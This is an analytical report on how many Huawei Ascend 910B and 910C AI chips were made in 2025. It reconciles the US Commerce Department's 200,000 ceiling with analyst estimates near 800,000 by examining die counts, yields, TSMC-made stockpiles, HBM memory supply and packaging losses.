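# How many Ascend AI chips Huawei makes: estimates from SMIC capacity, yields, TSMC-made dies and memory supply

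## What an Ascend chip is made of and how output is counted

Ascend is a line of AI chips that the Chinese technology company Huawei designs for training and running AI models in data centers. Huawei does not publish how many it makes. The US Commerce Department put the number for 2025 at 200,000 at most, several analysts put it at about 800,000, and Nvidia, the American company that leads the AI chip market, told the US government it was a million.

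These estimates mostly cover two products, the Ascend 910B and the newer Ascend 910C. Outsiders cannot count finished chips directly, so they estimate output from how much silicon Huawei could obtain, how much of it works, and how much memory is available to go with it. Small differences in how people count these parts produce large differences in the total, and some published totals are counts of different things.

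### The parts and their makers

People use "chip" to mean either a bare piece of silicon or the complete packaged device, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. In this report, "die" means the bare piece of silicon, and "chip" means the finished device that a customer buys.

Every Ascend chip has at least one logic die, which does the computing. A factory prints many copies of the die on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, then cuts them apart. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, which reports on photographs of the bare silicon, gives the 910B's logic die as 21.32 by 31.22 mm, or 665.61 mm². That is large for a single die, as Epoch AI puts the maximum at about 850 mm². CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a think-tank report that draws heavily on unnamed industry and government sources,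 estimates that only about 80 of Huawei's dies fit on a wafer.

Researchers at CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noticed that the 910B had fewer active computing cores than the original Ascend 910 of 2019. They suggested that Huawei might have shrunk the main die to get more from each wafer, but the photographs indicate that the die is larger. The original main die measured 456 mm², and about 120 fit on a wafer. An estimate that used the old size for the 910B would overstate the number of dies per wafer by half.

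The logic die needs a constant supply of data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies. Each stack is a separate component that Huawei has to obtain. According to CSET, most 910B models carry four stacks of 16 GB each, for 64 GB in total, while a lower-specification model, the 910B4, carries only two. The stacks sit beside the logic die on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. Thousands of short connections in the interposer link the stacks to the die, so data moves much faster than it could from ordinary memory on a circuit board. The package holds these parts together and connects them to the server.

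*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Huawei's technical paper on its largest system of that year, describes the 910C as two identical logic dies in one package, sharing eight memory stacks. CSIS identifies each die as a 910B die. According to TrendForce, the analyst Lennart Heim says the package contains two silicon interposers joined by an organic substrate, a simpler arrangement than Nvidia's. On that account a 910C is close to two 910Bs in one package, so the same stock of dies can be used for either product.

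HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, designs the logic die. TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, and SMIC, the largest in China, have both manufactured it using 7 nm-class processes, which are well behind the most advanced. Early accounts treated the 910B as Chinese-made, and CSET placed it on N+2, SMIC's second 7 nm-class process. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) later wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that the US government, the teardown company TechInsights and others had acquired both 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies.

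TechInsights reported the same of multiple 910C samples that October and also found parts from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). This is good evidence about where those samples came from but weaker evidence about SMIC's share of the total, because a few samples cannot establish a proportion, especially if Huawei used up its TSMC dies first.

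Huawei has depended mainly on Samsung for memory. According to Epoch AI, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was still producing very little HBM at the start of 2026. Packaging is more domestic. Nikkei's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* describes a team of Huawei engineers arriving in Jiangyin to turn SJ Semiconductor, then a little-known supplier, into a competitive packaging company. Asia Times considers packaging relatively immune to US restrictions because China already has a large and sophisticated packaging industry.

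### From wafer to sale

A 910C begins as two dies on a wafer. Engineers test the dies once the wafer is finished and reject those that do not work well enough. CSET found 910B models with 20 to 25 active cores, which suggests that Huawei can sell a die with a few dead cores as a lesser model. Good dies go to a packaging plant or into storage. At the plant, technicians join two dies with eight HBM stacks and test the result, and some packages fail. Huawei puts the packages that pass into servers, which it sells to other companies or keeps for its own cloud service.

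People count output at each of these stages. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a later SemiAnalysis study, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. But they expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 chips that year, using dies from both SMIC and TSMC, because it did not have the memory for more. The first forecast covers die production and the second covers finished chips, so quoting the SMIC figure as Huawei's output would nearly double the analysts' estimate.

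Estimates of annual output also depend on which stage of production an analyst counts. In its model of Huawei's memory supply, Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a wafer and finishing the chip, so a wafer started in September 2025 adds to 2026 output. Analysts also tend to quote factory capacity as of the end of a year, and most of the chips from that capacity arrive the following year. Storing dies can make the gap much longer. Huawei could package a TSMC die from 2024 in 2025 and install the chip in a data center in 2026, so analysts could count it in any of those three years.

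Production also differs from shipments, though writers often treat them as the same. Patel and colleagues, for example, describe their 2024 figure as both production and units shipped. The market research firm IDC counts shipments. Its data, which Reuters reviewed for *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (Khaleej Times, 2026), put Huawei's 2025 shipments in China at about 812,000 AI chips, out of a national total of roughly 4 million accelerator cards. This count leaves out chips that Huawei has finished but not yet delivered, and any that it sells abroad. It can also include chips made the year before, so Huawei's production in 2025 could have been higher or lower than its shipments.

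### Dies, chips and "NPUs"

The largest possible counting error is a factor of two, from counting each of the 910C's two logic dies as a chip, and papers by Huawei's own engineers make this error easy to commit. The CloudMatrix384 is named for its 384 Ascend chips, and the 2025 paper counts them that way, as 48 servers with eight chips each. *IndexServe* (2026), a paper with authors from Peking University and Huawei, describes the same machine, with the same 48 servers in 12 compute racks, as containing 768 "910C NPUs" of 64 GB each. (NPU, for neural processing unit, is Huawei's usual term for an AI chip.) *IndexServe* treats each logic die, with its half of the memory, as one NPU. *SMC-AI* (2026), a physics simulation paper, instead uses NPU for the whole package, with two dies and 128 GB.

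So a report of an order for 100,000 "910C NPUs" could mean 100,000 chips or 50,000. This ambiguity may have misled CSET, which noticed that Huawei's documentation first listed 50 cores for the top 910C model and later listed 24. CSET concluded that Huawei had cut the chip back to the level of the 910B, possibly because of manufacturing trouble. The CloudMatrix384 paper gives 24 cores for each of the two dies, so the later documents more likely describe one die and the earlier ones both.

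A chip count doesn't show how much silicon was used, because a 910C contains two logic dies and a 910B contains one. Patel and colleagues' figure for 2025 is 805,000 chips, of which 653,000 are 910Cs, which leaves 152,000 910Bs. Together those contain about 1.46 million logic dies. Their figure for 2024 is 507,000 chips, mostly 910Bs, which implies fewer than 761,000 dies. By their numbers, Huawei's output grew 59 percent in chips and more than 90 percent in dies.

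### The smallest of three limits

A chip needs logic dies, memory and a place on a packaging line, and a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. The number Huawei can finish in a year is therefore

**finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of:**

- good logic dies ÷ logic dies per chip
- HBM stacks ÷ HBM stacks per chip
- the number of packages the lines can start

Packaging yield is the share of chips that still work after assembly. It multiplies the whole expression because a failed package can waste both its dies and its memory. Die yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, is separate, and the formula already accounts for it by counting only good dies. If a source gives packaging capacity as working chips delivered rather than packages started, the figure already excludes failures, and packaging yield should not be applied to that limit again. The supplies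 of dies and memory include Huawei's stock at the start of the year.

An invented example shows how the limits interact. Suppose Huawei has 1 million good logic dies and 3.2 million HBM stacks. Its packaging lines can start 600,000 packages a year, and one in four of those packages fails. The table shows the result if Huawei makes only 910Bs, which use one die and four stacks each, or only 910Cs, which use two dies and eight stacks each.

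| Limit | Only 910Bs | Only 910Cs |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000,000 good dies allow | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 3,200,000 HBM stacks allow | 800,000 | 400,000 |
| Packaging lines allow | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Smallest of the three | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| After 75 percent packaging yield | 450,000 | 300,000 |

The same million dies would make a million 910Bs or 500,000 910Cs before any losses or shortages. After losses and shortages, they would make 450,000 910Bs, limited by packaging, or 300,000 910Cs, limited by memory. In the 910C case, 200,000 good dies are left over at the end of the year. They are not counted in that year's output but can be used the next year.

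The 910B and 910C both use four stacks of HBM per die, so whichever is scarcer for one chip, dies or memory, is also scarcer for the other. Switching from 910Cs to 910Bs raises the number of chips, but the same memory supply still covers the same number of dies. The exceptions are the 910B4, which uses two stacks, and any design without HBM, which probably includes one version of the Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 chip.

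Published estimates differ in whether they account for packaging losses. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that 2.9 million TSMC dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Those chips would use all 2.9 million dies (0.8 million plus twice 1.05 million), leaving none for packaging losses. CSIS converted a lower figure of 2 million dies to 1 million 910Cs, but added that, according to industry sources, only about 75 percent of 910Cs were surviving packaging at the time. That would leave 750,000. The same rate would cut the 910C part of the SemiAnalysis figure by more than 260,000 chips. The 75 percent rate is a single figure from unnamed sources in early 2025, and yields usually improve with practice, so applying it to every later month would be a mistake, though a smaller one than leaving out packaging losses altogether.

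Each 910C uses eight HBM stacks. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had acquired 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. This is a ceiling on production over several years, not an annual rate, and it assumes that all the stacks go into Huawei's chips.

### The export controls

Estimates have to allow for stockpiled parts because the United States cut off Huawei's supplies in stages. In 2020 it barred foreign manufacturers that rely on American technology from making Huawei's chips, which ended open production of Ascend dies at TSMC. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it tightened those rules a year later. Controls on HBM followed on December 2, 2024, with full compliance due on December 31, but Bloomberg had reported the plan in August, so buyers had months to stock up. Huawei had meanwhile obtained TSMC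 dies through the Chinese company Sophgo, and in January 2025 the United States issued a further rule to block such purchases. Huawei therefore began 2025 with large stocks of Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, but it has not published the size of either.

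## The Commerce Department's estimate: at most 200,000 chips in 2025

The lowest of the well-known estimates comes from the US Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on chips. Two of its officials each gave Congress a figure of 200,000 in June 2025, eight days apart. They were describing slightly different things, and the department has not published how it reached either figure.

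### What the officials told Congress

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke first, at a Senate budget hearing on June 4. In Rev's transcript, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*, Senator Chris Coons asked how many advanced chips China would make that year. Lutnick replied that the Chinese "say they're making them and they are not," and that the United States had restricted the tools for the best chips. Coons said the Financial Times had reported fewer than 400,000. Lutnick answered, "Yeah, I think probably closer to 200,000."

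This was an offhand correction to a senator's figure, and the speakers used units loosely. Less than a minute earlier, Lutnick had said that the United States was making 200,000 wafers. He expected this to reach 1.2 million, which he first called chips and then corrected to wafers. Coons then compared 200,000 Chinese chips with "millions" in the United States. The difference between chips and wafers matters because 200,000 wafers would have room for about 16 million dies of the size that Huawei uses.

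Coons had introduced the topic as AI chips when Lutnick gave his number, and neither man mentioned phones. Bloomberg nevertheless described the number as covering advanced chips for AI training or smartphones, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). That wider reading is also implausible because Huawei has sold a phone with a 7 nm processor since 2023, and one popular model would need far more than 200,000 processors.

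Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs the department's export control bureau, gave a more careful version of Lutnick's number at a House subcommittee hearing on June 12. Representative Bill Huizenga asked him whether the number was the government's formal estimate, and whether it meant Huawei's chips or all Chinese AI chips, as Zafar recounts in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Kessler answered that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000," according to Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025). He expected Huawei to deliver most or all of those chips to companies in China.

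Lutnick had given a rough number of chips made in China, and Kessler turned it into a ceiling on Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips. He also warned lawmakers that China was spending heavily on both the number and the quality of its chips, and that it was "critical for us not to have a false sense of security." When Representative Ami Bera called 200,000 a surprisingly small number and asked how China was closing the gap, Kessler talked about export policy. Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarized the hearing question by question, includes no explanation of how the department reached its estimate.

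Both officials had an interest in how lawmakers interpreted the estimate. Low Chinese output suggests that the department's controls are working, and a warning that China is catching up supports the larger enforcement budget that Kessler was there to request. These interests do not make the estimate wrong, but outsiders cannot check it for bias because the department has not published its method.

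Others soon used the figure in policy arguments without Kessler's qualifications. In July, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), wrote to Lutnick to oppose sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. He argued that Chinese companies could not match Nvidia's volume and cited Kessler as saying that Huawei could make "about 200,000" advanced chips, which turned Kessler's upper limit into a central estimate. For comparison, Moolenaar noted that one data center owned by the American company xAI already held more than 200,000 AI chips.

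Commerce does not appear to have given a newer figure. Senators asked Lutnick about Nvidia's chip sales to China in April 2026, but he gave no number for Chinese output, according to the transcript in Rev's *Commerce Department Budget Hearing*. Kessler's written testimony for his return to the House on July 14, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), is mostly about enforcement staff and penalties and contains no estimate of Huawei's production. The accounts of that hearing from Legis1, a political news service, and Govly's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) don't contain one either. In December 2025, the White House had worked from a far higher forecast of a few million 910Cs in 2026, which Commerce has not publicly reconciled with its own estimate.

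### The case for a low number

An estimate of 200,000 was plausible early in 2025. *Despite Huawei's progress, Nvidia continues to dominate AI chips market in China*, a comment from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, says that Huawei sold only 200,000 910Bs in 2024, when Nvidia sold a million H20s in China. For 2025 Huawei planned to make 300,000 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs. The total of 400,000 matches the number that Coons attributed to the Financial Times, so both may come from the same reporting. If Kessler was right, Huawei would make at most half of its target, which is no more than it sold in 2024.

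There were good reasons to expect it to miss the target. MERICS reports that the yield of the 910C had risen from 20 to 40 percent, compared with about 60 percent for leading makers of large AI chips. If these are die yields, as the comparison suggests, SMIC had gone from about 16 good dies per wafer to about 32, out of a possible 80 or so. MERICS also thought that Huawei and SMIC could not easily add capacity, because US and Dutch controls kept them from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. Wafers seem to have stayed scarce. In a December 2025 letter to Lutnick for the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Moolenaar cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's output. According to the same report, the government was giving Huawei's orders priority, which weakens the case a little.

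The estimate is more plausible if SMIC had made few Ascend dies before 2025. Most of the dies in the chips Huawei sold in 2024 could then have come from TSMC, and Huawei would have been starting domestic production almost from scratch just as the United States cut off the foreign supply. Moolenaar doubted that China could make the 910C at scale without TSMC, "or even at all."

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar view by comparing product plans. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he points out that the Ascend 950 models planned for 2026 have less processing power per chip than the 910C. He suggests that SMIC may be struggling, and that TSMC may have made most or even all of the 910B and 910C dies. This evidence is indirect, since a company short of wafers might choose a less powerful chip that it can make in larger numbers,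 even if its factory could produce the older design.

In his December 2025 article, McGuire called 800,000 chips for that year "double the highest public estimates." He listed estimates of 200,000 from Commerce, 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans, and 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips from SemiAnalysis, which he said expected a memory shortage to limit production.

McGuire's claim was wrong when he made it. In June, TrendForce had already relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei was set to deliver more than 800,000 910Bs and 910Cs in 2025, and noted that this far exceeded Lutnick's number. SemiAnalysis had published a 2025 forecast of 805,000 finished chips, which is hard to reconcile with the range McGuire attributes to the firm. His figure of 400,000 was the top of one group of estimates, and a second group was twice as high.

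The mistake does little damage to McGuire's main argument that Huawei is far behind Nvidia in total computing power. He calculated that Huawei would have about 5 percent of Nvidia's 2025 total with 800,000 chips and under 3 percent with 400,000. The higher figure is generous to Huawei because it assumes that all 800,000 chips are 910Cs, which would take 1.6 million dies, more than the SemiAnalysis forecast implies. But his article is poor support for the Commerce figure, because it makes the low estimates look closer to a consensus than they were.

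### How much silicon 200,000 chips would take

Commerce did not say how many wafers or what yields it had assumed. One can work backwards from its estimate, but the result may not resemble the department's own reasoning.

If all 200,000 chips were 910Cs, they would contain 400,000 good dies. If 75 percent of packages survived assembly, the rate CSIS reported for early 2025, Huawei would have to start about 267,000 packages, using about 533,000 good dies. If a fifth of the dies on each wafer were good, or 16 per wafer, SMIC would need to process about 33,000 wafers a year, or 2,800 a month.

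The table repeats the calculation for other products and for a die yield twice as high. It uses a 75 percent packaging yield throughout, although CSIS gave that figure for the 910C and the simpler 910B may have a higher yield.

| Output in a year | Good dies needed | Wafers a month at 16 good dies each | Wafers a month at 32 good dies each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 200,000 910Bs | 267,000 | 1,400 | 700 |
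| 200,000 910Cs | 533,000 | 2,800 | 1,400 |
| 300,000 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs | 667,000 | 3,500 | 1,700 |

The last row is the plan MERICS described. It has twice as many chips as the Commerce ceiling but needs only 25 percent more dies than 200,000 910Cs, because three-quarters of its chips are 910Bs. The product mix could therefore explain some of the apparent gap between Commerce and the early press reports. If Commerce was thinking mainly of 910Bs, however, the gap in dies is much wider.

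Yield matters even more. At 2,800 wafers a month, doubling the good dies per wafer from 16 to 32 raises annual output from 200,000 910Cs to 400,000. MERICS reported that yield had improved by about that much by early 2025. An analyst who had the right number of wafers but used a yield from some months earlier could have arrived at Kessler's ceiling, half the true figure. There is no evidence that this happened at Commerce.

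The wafer numbers are averages for wafers that SMIC started between about August 2024 and July 2025, given a five-month lag between starting a wafer and finishing a chip.

### What the 200,000 could refer to

Taken at face value, Kessler's statement covers every Ascend chip that Huawei could finish in 2025, whoever made the parts, and this reading is the hardest to defend. The 533,000 dies in the reconstruction are less than a fifth of the 2.9 million that SemiAnalysis believes Huawei obtained from TSMC. The 267,000 packages would need about 2.1 million HBM stacks, about a sixth of the 13 million that SemiAnalysis believes China acquired. Stocks that large would have let Huawei exceed 200,000 chips without any new dies from SMIC. Under this reading, the estimate can be right only if both stocks were much smaller or mostly gone by the start of 2025, or if packaging capacity was the limit.

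This version is also hard to reconcile with the roughly 812,000 shipments that IDC counted for 2025, even if Huawei made many of those chips earlier. If Huawei had sold nothing in 2024 and carried over all 507,000 chips that SemiAnalysis thinks it made that year, another 200,000 would bring the total to 707,000, over 100,000 fewer than IDC counted.

A second possibility is that Commerce counted only chips with dies from SMIC. This fits Lutnick's exchange with Coons, which was about what China itself would make and how restrictions on tools had held it back. A Taiwanese die in a Chinese package is arguably not Chinese production in that sense. Kessler may also have meant only domestic production when he said "capacity", though nothing in his answer excludes foreign dies.

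If the Commerce figure leaves out chips made with TSMC dies, it can be right even if Huawei's sales were high. The 805,000 chips in the SemiAnalysis forecast would need about 1.46 million dies. If SMIC supplied the 400,000 dies in 200,000 910Cs, the other 1.06 million could have come from Huawei's stock of TSMC dies. That is a little over a third of the estimated stock before packaging losses. But SemiAnalysis rejects the Commerce figure, and its own forecast for SMIC's dies in 2025 is several times higher, so a large disagreement about SMIC's output remains. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the dies, in which case even 200,000 chips would be too high.

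Kessler's answer suggests that his number covered the whole Ascend line, since Huizenga had asked him specifically what it covered and he named the line. He may still have meant only the 910C, the newest product and the one Reuters discussed in its report of the hearing, in which case any 910Bs would be additional. But even a ceiling of 200,000 for the 910C alone would not match the other estimates. It would be less than a third of the 653,000 910Cs that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2025, and twice the 100,000 that early press reports said Huawei planned to make.

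On the remaining interpretation, "capacity" meant what Huawei could make from new supplies alone, which would be well below 200,000 chips. HBM exports were restricted and there was little Chinese HBM to replace them, so Huawei could have finished few 910Bs or 910Cs in 2025 without stored memory. This interpretation fits the estimate only if Commerce excluded stored dies but included stored memory, which is the same as counting chips with SMIC dies.

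The figure is therefore most plausibly right if it counts only chips with SMIC-made dies. SMIC would then have been supplying Ascend with at most about 2,800 wafers a month at the low yield, or 1,400 at the higher one. However, Kessler did not say where the dies came from, and lawmakers who heard him had no reason to think he was leaving any out.

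## The analysts' estimate: about 800,000 chips in 2025

Most outside analysts count every Ascend chip that Huawei finishes or ships, whether SMIC or TSMC made its dies. Their totals for 2025 run from 700,000 to just over 800,000, about four times the Commerce Department's ceiling. Several of them took their numbers from one another, so there is less agreement than the totals suggest. They also disagree about how many of the chips were 910Cs, which changes the implied number of dies by hundreds of thousands.

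### What each analyst counted

The earliest of these numbers comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in April 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Huawei planned to deliver more than 800,000 chips. The customers included state-owned telecom carriers and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Most of those deliveries were still to come. Reuters expected mass shipments of the 910C to start as early as May, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Set to Test New Ascend 910D AI Chip* (2025), which also relays the Journal's story. The plan could still change, because some customers were discussing larger 910C orders after the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20.

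Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at the Japanese bank Mizuho, made a similar forecast in May. It was half a sentence in a note about Nvidia, which Saleem quotes in *Mizuho*, an article for the technology site Wccftech. Rakesh put the "910a/b/c potentially at 700k+ units" for 2025 and added that SMIC's yields were low. The "910a" is probably the original Ascend 910, which the other analysts leave out. Rakesh did not say whether he meant chips made or chips shipped. Saleem wrote in his headline that Huawei would "likely sell" more than 700,000. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, then summarized Saleem's article as a forecast of 700,000 shipments, without the "potentially" or the plus sign.

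Patel and colleagues published their SemiAnalysis estimates on September 8, 2025, so their total of 507,000 chips for 2024 is retrospective. Their total of 805,000 for 2025 is a forecast only for the last four months of the year, which makes it less uncertain than a forecast made in the spring.

In its dataset of AI chip sales, Epoch AI estimates about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs for 2025, up from a total of about 450,000 chips in 2024. Its 2026 report on Huawei says the company "produced 800,000 Ascend units in 2025". That report's figure is retrospective and counts production, whereas IDC counted shipments.

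In February 2025, the Financial Times also reported the plan for 400,000 chips in 2025 that MERICS described, along with a figure of 200,000 910Bs for 2024, as Tsai and Li recount in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. But the Chinese business site 36kr put 910B shipments in 2024 at about 400,000, and both SemiAnalysis and the research firm Bernstein put them at 450,000, according to Epoch AI. The Financial Times figure was half of these or less, even though 2024 had already ended. The newspaper's sources may have known about only part of Huawei's output, in which case the 2025 plan they described was probably too low as well.

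### Why analysts expected more than SMIC could supply

The high estimate depends on stockpiled parts. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC struggled to get production going, and that the 2.9 million dies from TSMC sustained Huawei's output through 2024 and 2025. They think Huawei would otherwise have made far fewer chips. Much of the stockpiled Korean memory came from Samsung, which shipped it to China in the last weeks before the export controls took effect.

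On these numbers, Huawei hardly needed SMIC. Epoch AI attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of about 50,000 910Cs in 2024. That would leave about 457,000 910Bs, so the year's chips would contain roughly 560,000 dies. The chips for 2025 contain about 1.46 million. Both years together come to about 2 million dies, or 2.7 million if a quarter of packages failed, which is still less than the TSMC stock.

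A total of 805,000 chips is therefore compatible with almost any estimate of how many dies SMIC made. Huawei could have finished that many chips even if McGuire is right that SMIC made few or none of the dies. SMIC could also have made a large number, as Patel and colleagues believe. They expected the stock of TSMC-made dies to last until about the middle of 2026 with SMIC producing as well, so by their account Huawei was collecting dies faster than it could find memory for them.

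Patel and colleagues call the figure of 200,000 chips "significantly off the mark", mainly because of the stock of TSMC-made dies and because SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a small share of its advanced wafers, perhaps less than 10 percent.

Neither reason proves the Commerce Department wrong. If its officials meant only chips with SMIC-made dies, the size of the TSMC stock is irrelevant. The argument about SMIC is weaker for 2025 than for later years, because Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach that level "as soon as early next year", meaning 2026. Their real disagreement with Commerce is over how much SMIC made in 2025, and their article is hard to interpret on this point.

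The analysts' forecast for SMIC is a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Taken literally, that would require about 2.5 million dies, at two dies per 910C. But they also calculate that Huawei would have made 1.175 million chips in 2025 if it had had enough memory for all its dies, which is fewer than the nearly 1.5 million chips in the SMIC forecast alone. McGuire reads that forecast as up to 1.5 million dies. A million dies for 910Cs and half a million for 910Bs would make about a million chips, which is much closer to 1.175 million. Even 1.5 million dies is nearly four times the 400,000 in 200,000 910Cs.

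Memory accounts for the difference between 1.175 million chips and 805,000. Patel and colleagues cite trade talks as evidence that memory was scarcer than dies. Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines. This is suggestive, but negotiators may ask only for what they think they can get. The idea that memory was scarcer also fits poorly with the Wall Street Journal's later report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's output, since there would be less need to ration wafers if Huawei already had more dies than it could use.

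McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for a figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. That figure may also come from the memory forecast, but there Patel and colleagues give a range of 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs for 2026, and only for chips with Chinese-made HBM.

### How independent the estimates are

Epoch AI's figures for Huawei combine the work of other analysts, because Huawei publishes nothing comparable to the data available for Nvidia and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales from the company's revenue and prices, and Cambricon's annual report gives 127,673 units produced in 2025.

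Epoch AI had two full breakdowns for 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, while Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. Epoch AI trusted SemiAnalysis more because the firm has expertise in semiconductors and its analysis was far more detailed than the estimates Epoch AI knew only from press reports. Those reasons are sensible, but they mean that Epoch AI's figure of 600,000 910Cs is a rounded version of the SemiAnalysis estimate.

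The published margin of error also reflects this choice. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2025 output had the computing power of about 530,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip analysts often use as a yardstick. It puts a 90 percent probability on the true figure being between 450,000 and 620,000. At the same conversion rates, the mix of chips estimated by Bernstein, an established research firm, comes to only about 390,000, well below that range. The range mainly measures how uncertain the total would be if SemiAnalysis were roughly right.

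The 2026 report uses a model of Huawei's memory supply to forecast 2026 output. The model takes Huawei's earlier output as an input, so it doesn't independently check the 2025 estimate. Epoch AI starts with China's stockpile of foreign memory and assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei. It then subtracts the memory used for about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, allowing for failed packages, to find how much remained for 2026.

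The model provides a limited check on the 800,000 figure. A shortfall would have meant that Huawei could not have made that many chips from its memory stock. The model instead showed enough memory left over for 280,000 more 910Cs, so the figure is feasible. But many lower figures would pass the same test. If Huawei had made half as many chips, the model would show more memory left over.

Other writers have since reused Epoch AI's numbers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates the total AI computing power available to China, counts about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs by adding Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025. The author considers the totals for Chinese chipmakers fairly reliable because they can come directly from company reports, but Huawei's totals do not come from such reports.

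ChinaTalk also reports that a colleague's separate estimate, based on demand for computing in China, reached nearly the same national total, equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s. This agreement is poor evidence about Huawei's output, because Huawei's chips make up only about 700,000 of the 2.8 million. Halving Huawei's share would lower the total to about 2.45 million, still well within the article's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

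Excluding the estimates that depend on SemiAnalysis leaves five that may have separate origins: those from SemiAnalysis, the Journal's sources, Mizuho, Bernstein and IDC. Even these may have influenced one another. Rakesh and SemiAnalysis both published after the Journal's story, and an analyst whose number is close to one already in the news has less reason to keep checking it. IDC's count is the most useful support for the total because it came after the year had ended. It is within 1 percent of the SemiAnalysis forecast, though some of that closeness must be luck, because IDC counted shipments in China while SemiAnalysis forecast production.

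Outsiders can check some of the evidence behind the high estimates. Teardowns have found TSMC dies and Korean memory in 910Cs, and the dates of the memory controls are public. Patel and colleagues use company revenue reports to trace suspected memory smuggling through two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday. Epoch AI has published its model and inputs. This evidence helps show that Huawei had foreign parts and roughly how many it might have had, but it doesn't include a count of finished chips.

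The counts themselves are much harder to check. Patel and colleagues introduce their totals with "our data shows" and do not name a source. They call their yield assumptions conservative but do not state them in the text. Part of the article is behind a paywall, but they introduce that part as a discussion of Nvidia's prospects in China and of Chinese and American computing power, so it may not explain the Huawei totals either. The Journal and the Financial Times relied on unnamed sources. Mizuho and Bernstein write for clients, and the press has reported their totals without the calculations.

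Their article is also inconsistent about Huawei's output in 2025. In the introduction, Patel and colleagues expect Huawei to be able to make "millions of chips this year" and to run short of memory the next. Later they forecast 805,000 chips for 2025, citing a memory shortage. Given this inconsistency, their total is best read as "about 800,000".

### How many dies the chips contain

The 1.46 million dies in the SemiAnalysis forecast for 2025 (653,000 × 2 + 152,000) exclude those lost in assembly. If 75 percent of packages survived assembly, as CSIS reported for early 2025, Huawei would have used about 1.94 million good dies; at the 80 percent that Epoch AI assumes, about 1.82 million. At four HBM stacks per die, the finished chips contain about 5.8 million stacks.

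The other estimates imply fewer dies, in some cases many fewer. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, from September 2025, cites unnamed people who expected Huawei to distribute up to a million dies that year, including dies in storage and allowing for production failures. They also expected about 300,000 910Cs, which would use 600,000 of the dies and leave at most 400,000 for 910Bs. That makes up to 700,000 chips, the same total as Bernstein's, with a similar mix.

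| Estimate for 2025 | 910Bs | 910Cs | All chips | Dies in the chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Financial Times, reported by Tsai and Li | 300,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Bloomberg | up to 400,000 | 300,000 | up to 700,000 | up to 1,000,000 |
| Bernstein, reported by Epoch AI | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Epoch AI dataset | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1,458,000 |

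Patel and colleagues' estimate is only 15 percent above Bernstein's in chips but almost 40 percent above it in dies. The table omits the Journal's and Mizuho's totals because the reports of them don't split the chips between 910Bs and 910Cs. More than 800,000 chips could contain from 800,000 dies, if nearly all were 910Bs, to over 1.6 million, if nearly all were 910Cs.

Bloomberg's reporting gives some reason to doubt the high share of 910Cs. It says Huawei struggled to ship the chip for much of 2025, partly because joining two dies in one package is difficult, though output improved over the summer. If mass shipments began in May, Huawei would have had to deliver about 80,000 910Cs a month through December to reach 653,000. Reaching Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 would have taken fewer than 40,000 a month.

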